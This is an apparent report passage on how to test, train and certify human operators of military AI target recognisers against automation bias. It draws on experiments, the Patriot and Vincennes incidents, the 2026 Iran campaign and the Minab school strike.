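Testers start with cases whose correct answers they know, such as 400 labelled drone pictures, and collect the machine's output for each. They choose what share of the outputs will be wrong and don't tell the operators which ones are. Errors the machine made in earlier stress tests are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot.

The testers then compare the results of the operators alone, the machine alone, and the two together. An operator who has already seen a picture may remember it, so no operator sees the same picture twice. Half the operators work on the first 200 pictures alone and the second 200 with the machine, and the other half do the reverse. The testers also vary the time allowed for each picture, from 30 seconds in some runs to 8 in others, and give the operator one video feed in some runs and four in others. If operators catch most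 errors with one feed and few with four, the commander learns how many feeds one person can safely watch.

The timing of the machine's answer also matters. If operators must answer before they see the machine's answer, the tester can tell which answers the advice changed. But this also makes operators examine every picture for themselves, which they might not do on a real display that shows the label at once, so a careful trial includes both arrangements.

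People can act on a wrong alert, which psychologists call an error of commission. They can also miss something because no alert came, which is an error of omission. Testing for omissions requires pictures that show a launcher but where the machine has marked nothing.

The share of wrong outputs to include in a trial is harder to choose. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A trial with 20 per cent wrong outputs may therefore make operators more alert than they would be with a system that errs 2 per cent of the time. But at 2 per cent, a tester needs 5,000 cases to get 100 errors, and even with 100 errors, the estimate of how often operators catch them has a margin of about 10 percentage points either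 way. The margin is wider if each operator judges several of the errors, because those judgements are not independent.

### Two mistakes behind one accuracy figure

An operator who receives advice can go wrong by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. The table shows invented results for two crews that each judged 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Right outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
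|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 78 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 86% |
| Crew B | 68 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 86% |

Both crews made the correct decision 86 per cent of the time. But crew A accepted 60 per cent of the wrong outputs, and crew B only 10 per cent. Crew B also rejected 15 per cent of the right ones. If the outputs were buildings to strike, crew A would have approved 12 wrong buildings and crew B two. If they were warnings of incoming missiles, crew B would have dismissed 12 real ones.

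A change in the machine's error rate would also affect the crews differently. If haze raised the rate to 50 per cent and each crew kept the same habits, crew A's correct decisions would fall to 69 per cent, while crew B's would stay at about 88 per cent. If the error rate instead fell to 2 per cent, crew A would score 96 per cent and crew B 85 per cent. A trial in good conditions with a good machine would therefore favour crew A, even though it does worse when the machine is often wrong.

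### Nine thousand civilians and an aircraft to identify

The largest experiment on this question in a military scenario is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It surveyed 9,000 civilian adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft were obscured.

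After each answer, most respondents received advice and could change their minds. The survey randomly described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as extensively tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right was also random. Some rounds had no advice, for comparison.

Willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell with experience. Respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about 3.5 percentage points. Respondents who got every practice aircraft right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared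 with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

These percentages count every changed answer, whether the respondent corrected a mistake on good advice or abandoned a right answer on bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign people their level of experience with AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the curve. Survey respondents also faced no real-world consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

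### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier military studies were mostly surveys of attitudes.

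The study measured mistakes, not just switching, in the easier rounds with AI advice, where respondents could check the answer against a guide. Across all these rounds, including those with right advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The 95 per cent intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for civilians, do not overlap.

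Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets answered three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores addresses some of these problems.

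The study also reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The counts suggest that this is not strong evidence that people trust machines too little. The cadet percentage is based on 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the study counts people as following advice only if they switched answers. If half the advice was right, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of roughly 258 rounds with right advice. Cadets did well in practice, so the AI had probably agreed with their first answer in most of those rounds. A tester who wants to measure under-reliance should count only the rounds in which right advice contradicted the operator's first answer.

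Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as good judgement, which it would be in service if the description were accurate. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Publishing an exaggerated account of a system's testing could therefore lead careful officers to accept more of its errors.

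These findings all come from a survey that used still pictures, and the respondents were student cadets, not serving officers. They had to answer before they saw the advice, which may have reduced automation bias, and the design could not detect omissions. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the survey with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

### When a person and a machine do better together

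Pairing a skilled analyst with a machine can lower accuracy even if the machine is often right. Military Times gave 2024 accuracy figures of 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts. If both had to answer yes or no about the same pictures, and their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 50 per cent of the pictures, both be wrong on 6 per cent, and disagree on 43 per cent.

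A team that always sided with whichever was right, the analysts or Maven, would reach 94 per cent, well above either alone. A team that tossed a coin at each disagreement would reach 72 per cent, 12 points below the analysts without Maven. To beat the analysts, the team has to pick the right side in more than 78 per cent of disagreements, so a trial should record what operators do when they disagree with the machine. A more accurate recogniser would change this threshold, so a threshold from 2024 does not settle how operators should use a current system.

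Some people do choose well between their own answer and the adviser's. Among Horowitz and Kahn's respondents with little confidence in their own ability, about half of the relevant changes of answer were improvements for those who knew little about AI, and nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. The advice was right only half the time. If this group's first answers were also no better than guesses, its final answers were better than the people or the adviser would have given alone. Perhaps the disagreement made them reconsider what they had seen.

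Military evidence for such gains is mostly about speed and quantity. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The gain in valid solutions in the Air Force's first DASH experiment was similar. Neither result includes a score for the machine alone, so neither shows that people and machine together were more accurate than the better of the two alone. The Pentagon's planned MYSTIC DEPOT test system is meant to measure people alone, the machine alone and the two together.

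### Patriot, Aegis and the habits of two services

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In the first case, the system classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew fired. The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. According to Breaking Defense, these were two of only 11 Patriot launches, and the Army had brought in new measures to put people firmly in control before the second shootdown.

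Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures in which an automated decision aid made an error, the system for telling friend from foe failed, and the Army's established practice was to use the automated settings. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* attributes the Tornado's loss mainly to automation and its speed, although other systems might have prevented the loss if they had worked.

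Missile attacks were also very rare compared with aircraft flights. Brookings cites a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. A system that mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile would raise about eight false alarms in that time, almost as many as the real attacks. A crew trained mainly on exercises full of incoming missiles would expect most alarms to be real. Testers should therefore run some long trials in which nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

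John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for 35 years, concluded that when a crew lacks training, an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may have the authority to stop a launch but not know when to use it.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two US air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis. Both can detect, classify and engage targets with varying amounts of human involvement. On an Aegis ship, the captain and crew set rules in advance for which threats the system may engage and how. CSET concludes that organisations can use similar technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can create or reduce automation bias. A trial with Navy crews would therefore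 be weak evidence about how Army crews would use the same software.

The best-known case of people rejecting a machine's correct output also involves Aegis. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. A rule telling crews to distrust the machine whenever they felt unsure could not have saved the airliner.

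Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on operators. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places the main risk in how people use machines and over-rely on them, not in the technology itself. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot incidents to argue that the way armed forces buy and develop software also causes accidents. In an earlier Patriot failure, during the 1991 Gulf War, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

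Ding's argument implies that if every crew in a trial accepts the same planted error, the likely cause is the display, the software or the procedure, and more vigilance from individual operators won't help much. If only two crews in ten accept it, training is a more plausible remedy.

### The 2026 Iran campaign

The US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 used this kind of teamwork on a large scale. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, about 340 a day.

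Accounts differ on what the language model Claude did. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to do so.

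A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer on each by working in parallel. Twenty reviewers working around the clock could give each target almost half an hour, and staff may have examined many of the sites before the war. To judge the quality of the review, one would need to know how many people checked each target, for how long, and against what evidence.

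Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too much to a language model that gives articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. They add that operators learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has identified its weaknesses. Both predictions are reasonable, but the essay reports no measurements from the campaign.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission reached the same total. The mission found that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe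 the strike was a war crime. Another UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October, so most of what is public about the cause comes from unnamed officials. According to Egypt Independent (2026), a general from outside Central Command took over the inquiry, and lawmakers say Central Command has held the report since receiving a first version in April. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

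Press accounts of the Minab school strike agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to a September Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), satellite pictures showed walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. Intelligence officers are supposed to check older targeting data against newer imagery, according to a New York Times report printed in the Oman Observer.

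The officials disagree about AI's role in the strike. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and outdated target lists. Semafor points out that a reviewer who had the old information and did not compare new pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes, said that Maven included the site among its recommendations and that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

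These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An AI system can pass on a human error, and people can then trust the result more because it came from the system. But nobody has publicly established that the recommendation changed the outcome. Officers working from the same record without Maven might have chosen the same site, and there is no public evidence that a language model helped select it.

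Staff may also have ignored a correct warning. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had disregarded repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets. If this account and Bloomberg's are both correct, people accepted a wrong output and ignored a correct one about the same site. General advice to trust the software less would have addressed only the first mistake.

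Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second AI check helps only if it uses newer evidence than the record it checks and staff act on its warnings.

### Whether approval amounts to control

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Testers can check that claim for a particular crew and system by planting errors and measuring the difference between the share of right recommendations the crew approves and the share of wrong ones it approves.

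Suppose 30 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and a crew approves 97 per cent of the right ones and 95 per cent of the wrong ones. It lets through 28 or 29 of the 30 wrong targets. It also rejects about 29 right ones, so its total of about 31 rejections might look like careful scrutiny. A crew that approved only 20 per cent of the wrong targets would stop 24 of them. A person would have approved every strike in both cases, so human approval alone doesn't show how many wrong targets a crew stops.

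A trial could also separate the causes that accounts of Minab do not distinguish. Testers would give 30 of 1,000 simulated sites records that were correct years ago but conflict with a recent satellite picture. Some crews would see an AI recommendation and others only the record. Some crews would also receive alerts about old data, and testers would vary the time for each site from one minute to twenty. They should also vary the share of harmless sites that trigger an alert, since crews may stop reading alerts that appear on almost every site.

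If crews with 20 minutes catch most of the 30 wrong cases and crews with one minute catch few, time pressure is causing the misses. If crews who see no AI recommendation approve as many of the 30 as crews who see one, deference to the AI can't be the main cause, and the record needs fixing. If crews miss the changed sites even with 20 minutes and no recommendation, the most likely explanation is that nobody opened the newer picture.

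## Training operators to know when to doubt

Operators can't stay suspicious of every output for a whole shift, so training has to teach them which outputs to check. Stress-test results show which those are, but a table of failure rates is of little use at a console. Someone has to turn it into a short list of conditions under which the system tends to fail, with an example of the typical error and a required check for each.

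### From test results to a short list

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which failures of a language model are worth teaching. They work equally well for a target recogniser:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct outputs in the group

Warning operators about a group with high coverage can prevent many errors, and if the group also has a high error ratio, few of their checks are wasted. The table applies both measures to the invented recogniser from the earlier discussion of failure rates, using the planned mix of conditions.

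| Condition | Share of cases | Failure rate | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 2% | 25% | 0.02 |
| Haze | 20% | 6% | 22% | 0.06 |
| Snow | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Decoys | 2% | 45% | 16% | 0.82 |

A list with only snow and decoys would cover about 53 per cent of the errors and require checks in 10 per cent of cases. Adding haze would raise that to 75 per cent of the errors but triple the number of checks, and 94 of every 100 outputs checked in haze would be right. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, but they suggest that a ratio of 0.33 may justify a warning where the stakes are as high as in medical diagnosis. The list also has to change when the enemy's tactics do. If decoys made up 40 per cent of cases, they would account for about 85 per cent of the errors.

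The finished list might look like this:

| Condition | Typical error | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility below 800 metres | Misses launchers or labels them as lorries | Compare with radar |
| Snow lying on the vehicle | Labels a launcher as a lorry | Get a view from another angle |
| Identical launchers close together | Reports inflatable decoys as real | Look for engine heat or movement |
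| Site record older than the newest picture | Repeats the old description | Open the picture and describe the building |

Operators must be able to see each condition that calls for doubt, or the software must display it. The condition "inputs unlike the training data" would be accurate but useless, because operators don't know what the training data contained.

Operators need a way to check a doubtful output as much as they need a warning to doubt it. In an earlier experiment that Stringham and colleagues re-examined, teaching people a language model's weaknesses did not make them more accurate when they worked with it, possibly because people who knew the model was probably wrong still couldn't answer the question themselves. Similarly, an operator who distrusts the system's label for a vehicle in snow can't correct it without another view of the vehicle.

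Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could anticipate the model's failures. They asked 20 people which of 20 exam questions they would give to the model, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen people improved. But accuracy fell on four subjects, including a drop from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit the question. Trainers should therefore include near misses, such as a vehicle parked on snow but with none on its roof, if the recogniser handles that case well. The study is encouraging but weak evidence, because everyone saw the same questions twice and it had no untaught comparison group.

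### What an alert is worth

An alert can be much less likely to indicate a real target in degraded conditions than in clear ones. Suppose 2 per cent of the objects in an area are real targets. In clear conditions the system detects 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other objects. In degraded conditions it detects 70 per cent and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent.

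| Out of 1,000 objects | Clear | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 20 | 20 |
| Targets detected | 19 | 14 |
| Targets missed | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms | 49 | 196 |
| Total alerts | 68 | 210 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 28% | 7% |

Many people would guess that an alert in clear conditions is right about 95 per cent of the time. They confuse the chance that a target sets off an alert with the chance that an alert comes from a target, and so they overlook the 980 objects that aren't targets. Written with probabilities, the calculation is

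P(target | alert) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28

To use the formula, an operator has to weight each percentage by how common targets and other objects are. The table uses natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of cases, so the weighting is already done and the operator only has to compare 19 real targets with 49 false alarms. Trainers can make this concrete by handing out 68 pictures that triggered alerts and having the class sort them into real targets and false alarms.

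An alert that is right 7 per cent of the time is still useful, because an object picked at random has only a 2 per cent chance of being a target. It may justify a second look, but not a strike. Suppose the operator checks each alert with a radar that is unaffected by the weather and confirms 90 per cent of real targets and 5 per cent of other objects. About 13 of the 14 correct alerts and 10 of the 196 false ones would pass, so a confirmed alert would be right about 56 per cent of the time. This figure holds only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated.

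Operators who see 196 false alarms for every 14 real targets may stop responding to alerts altogether. Huegli (2021) calls this the cry-wolf effect in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, a study of airport security screeners. Training can't fully make up for a badly chosen alarm threshold. Parasuraman and Riley observe in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that designers often set the threshold without considering how rare the real condition is. If a stricter setting detected 80 per cent of targets in clear conditions, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 62 per cent of alerts would be right, but the system would miss four targets in 20 instead of one.

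### Practising with a machine that fails

Operators can learn these figures in a classroom and still accept the next wrong output. A laboratory in Berlin has tested whether experiencing failures during practice helps. Participants managed a space capsule's simulated life-support system while doing two other small tasks. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis, which participants could check against the system's readings.

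In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had participants use an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports in its summary of the experiment that about a fifth of the participants later followed a wrong diagnosis, and that people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without fully checking them.

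Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested missed alarms instead, with 24 engineering students. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail, but only half experienced failures in training, where the aid missed two faults out of ten. In the later test, 18 per cent of those students overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only been warned. For the second fault that the aid missed, the rates were almost equal, at 18 and 22 per cent. One miss during the test had apparently taught the second group what the first had learned in training, but in an air-defence battery the first miss could be an incoming missile.

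Practice with missed alarms did not help the students reject a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 per cent followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. The researchers conclude that people judge each function of an aid separately. A crew that has practised with launchers the recogniser missed may therefore still accept a wrong label, so trainers need to give crews practice with each type of error on the list.

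Manzey and colleagues measured how long the effect of a failure lasted. They gave some of their 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, followed by 5 or 20 correct ones and then another wrong one. Of those who saw the early failure, 4.5 per cent followed this last wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4 per cent of the others. The difference is based on only 11 mistakes, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals, about 1 to 15 and 11 to 35 per cent, overlap slightly. Trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but the students kept checking. In the longer, two-hour sessions, those who saw the early failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others.

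Checking did not always help. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. A required check should therefore make the operator report a detail, such as the number of wheels on the vehicle or the date on the picture, because an operator can click a box to confirm a check without doing it.

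Manzey also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review which concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The experiments suggest that training can reduce the bias, which is compatible with the review if "prevent" means eliminate. Some students still followed wrong advice after they had seen the aid fail. Instructions may help a little too. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites a flight simulation in which people who had learned about automation bias and been urged to verify the system did better than a control group. Crews in the simulation were as prone to the bias as individuals, so adding a second operator is not a reliable remedy.

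Seeing too many failures in training can make operators distrust a system even where it works well. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people watched an AI tool attempt to draw diagrams, then decided how much to pay to use it. The more errors they had seen, the less they offered. If a recogniser fails mainly in snow, most of its failures in training should also be in snow, so that crews learn to distrust it only there.

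### False threats at airport checkpoints

The Berlin experiments ended within a day of the failures, so they don't show whether a crew would still be checking a month later. Airports address this by making practice part of the job. Real bombs and guns are very rare in cabin baggage, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag. They typically do this with 1 to 4 per cent of bags.

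A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the image removed. The software records hits and misses. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. But the planted images were easier, and screeners found a larger share of them than the 79 per cent of smuggled items they caught. The hit rate on planted images rose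 over the four years, perhaps because the screeners had improved or had come to know the images.

Planted images can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34 per cent of a sample either had visible flaws, such as a bomb that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on scores seems to be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that without badly aligned images the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

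A military version could insert recorded recogniser errors into an analyst's daily work and reveal each one after the analyst responds. The software would have to delete every planted error before anything left the console, or a false launcher might enter a targeting database. It should also count how often the analyst rejects correct labels, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The airport data contained no usable count of such false alarms.

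Commanders should not judge an individual on a few results. Buser and colleagues found that separating stronger from weaker screeners with modest reliability took about 100 planted images, and that decisions affecting a person's job required about twice as many. At three planted errors a shift, an analyst would need more than a month of shifts to reach 100. Buser and colleagues also recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent, and continuing covert tests. Without covert tests, screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that no planted image is present.

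### Confidence, explanations and delay

Training only helps if operators remember it, but an interface can prompt them as they make a decision. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several such prompts. When people could see the AI's confidence, they followed the AI more often if it was right and less often if it was wrong.

That benefit depends on the confidence being accurate. In the earlier calibration example, the recogniser reported 95 per cent confidence in haze but was right only 70 per cent of the time. A safer display would show the accuracy that testers measured at the reported confidence level in similar weather, so the operator in haze would see 70 per cent. The display would need a way to detect haze, and it would have no figure to show for untested conditions.

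Explanations have done less well. Participants in *Engaging with AI* found detailed reasoning helpful, but it did not noticeably change how much they relied on the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that the features that made people trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a correct answer. An explanation is more useful if it directs the operator to evidence, such as the date of a bridge survey, than if it only makes the conclusion sound reasonable.

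Questions from the AI worked better. In *Engaging with AI*, they significantly improved people's ability to tell when to follow its suggestions. A recogniser might prompt the operator to name the visible feature that rules out a fuel lorry, which makes the operator look at the vehicle. But answering takes time, and a question on every picture would become a nuisance, so it makes sense to ask only in the conditions on the failure list.

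Another option is to make operators give their own answer before they see the machine's. Teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had an initial answer. When that answer was correct, wrong AI advice misled them in only 1.7 per cent of cases. They missed 3.9 per cent of the opportunities to correct a wrong answer with the AI's help. These rates don't show that judging first reduces errors, because that requires a comparison with people who see the advice immediately. The study also found that when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. This suggests a drawback of judging first, because an operator who has already decided that an object is a lorry may give too much weight to any sensor reading that supports that answer.

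The evidence for a forced delay is older and indirect. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which an aid carried out its own repair plan unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than people with a less automated one. In Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, operators could approve a similar aid's plan immediately, and those with the most automated aid accepted its diagnoses fastest. A fixed waiting period may therefore encourage checking, but Manzey and colleagues caution that the 2002 result is hard to interpret because the groups worked under different time pressure and practice effects were strong. Waiting also doesn't guarantee attention. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 of 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had already looked at all the necessary readings.

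### When seconds count

A battery commander with a missile 30 seconds away has no time to read a list or answer a question. The 2010 review strengthens this objection, because it found that operators become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention. They are therefore most likely to skip a check when they are busiest.

Commanders can, however, choose the checks beforehand and tie them to conditions that the software or the crew can recognise quickly. Suppose the battery must launch its interceptor at least 12 seconds before impact, which leaves the crew 18 seconds to decide. That is enough time to confirm the track with a second radar, which takes 4 seconds, but not to call air-traffic control, which takes 25. The commander can order in advance that in heavy radar clutter, the crew fires only if the second radar confirms the track. The order must also state what to do if that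 radar is not working. The default might be to hold fire near an airliner route and to launch over an empty sea. Aegis crews already work with rules set in advance.

With such an order, the crew has one short drill to rehearse. Trainers can test whether it works by planting false tracks in a simulator and counting how many the crew rejects within 18 seconds, with and without the drill. They should also include tracks of real missiles, because a drill that stops false launches by delaying every launch would be no improvement.

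Such rules cover only the conditions that someone foresaw. An enemy who learns that clutter triggers an extra check can create clutter to gain 4 seconds, so a red team should try to exploit the rule before the crew relies on it. Sometimes there will also be too little time for a useful check. Commanders then have to decide whether the machine's output is accurate enough in those conditions to act on without one, and if it isn't, training the operator won't solve the problem.

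Many military decisions allow more time than this. Staff planning a strike on a fixed building can usually look at a recent picture first, and a rule can require this check whenever the picture is newer than the site record.

### What military programmes ask for

It is hard to tell from published American documents how much of this crews practise, because most set requirements for programmes and don't describe courses. Browne and Bailey propose that a system should meet five criteria before it enters service, including human readiness. They ask whether users understand what the system can and can't do, whether procedures explain how to use its output, and whether doctrine states when the system may act without a person.

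*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, includes a checklist for a programme's requirements. The checklist covers whether the requirements involve the people who will use the system, define what happens outside the model's safe limits, and give users a way to correct its recommendations and report problems. It has no item on teaching operators those limits or letting them practise with failures, so a programme could satisfy every item and still field a system whose crews had never seen it make a mistake.

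The reporting requirement could still help trainers. If crews report a new type of error, testers can measure how often it occurs and add it to the failure list, and trainers can plant examples in the next month's practice. Kahn and colleagues' CSET report attributes automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation, so trainers should also pass the reports to the engineers and commanders who can change the display or the procedure.

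## Using test results to approve, limit and retest a system

At the end of testing, the official who decides whether a target recogniser enters service may have accuracy curves, red-team reports, failure rates under a dozen conditions and scores from several crews. An assurance case connects these results to the decision by stating a claim about the system, listing the evidence and explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Anyone who disagrees can then point to the step they reject.

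### One narrow claim

A claim that testers can check has to name the version, the conditions and the standard. For a target recogniser, it might read as follows:

*Release 4 of the recogniser uses the drone's slant-view camera in daylight, with visibility of at least 800 metres, and an analyst checks every label. Under these conditions, no more than 3 in 100 of its labels enter the targeting database wrong.*

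The table breaks this claim into parts. It uses the earlier result of 172 right answers out of 200 at 800 metres and an invented crew trial.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 81.5% of labels are right at 800 metres | 172 right out of 200 pictures | Real haze is harder than the simulated haze |
| Analysts stop at least 86.4% of wrong labels | 216 stopped out of 240 | The trial allowed more time than the job does |
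| The test pictures resemble those in service | Flight records and camera settings | The unit has a different camera |
| The crew can tell when visibility falls below 800 metres | Trials of a visibility gauge | The gauge is at the airfield and the haze is at the target |
| The unit is running release 4 | A check of the installed software | The supplier updates it remotely |

Both percentages are lower bounds at 95 per cent confidence. If up to 18.5 per cent of labels are wrong and analysts miss up to 13.6 per cent of those, then at most 0.185 × 0.136, or 2.5 per cent, of all labels are both wrong and missed. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90 per cent. An official who wants 95 per cent confidence overall can ask for each bound at 97.5 per cent. This raises the maximum share to 2.8 per cent, which still meets the claim.

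Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the wrong labels in the crew trial were typical of those the recogniser produces at 800 metres. If the trial used errors that were easier to spot, the real analysts will miss more of them. The claim also leaves out launchers that the recogniser fails to report, which need a separate claim.

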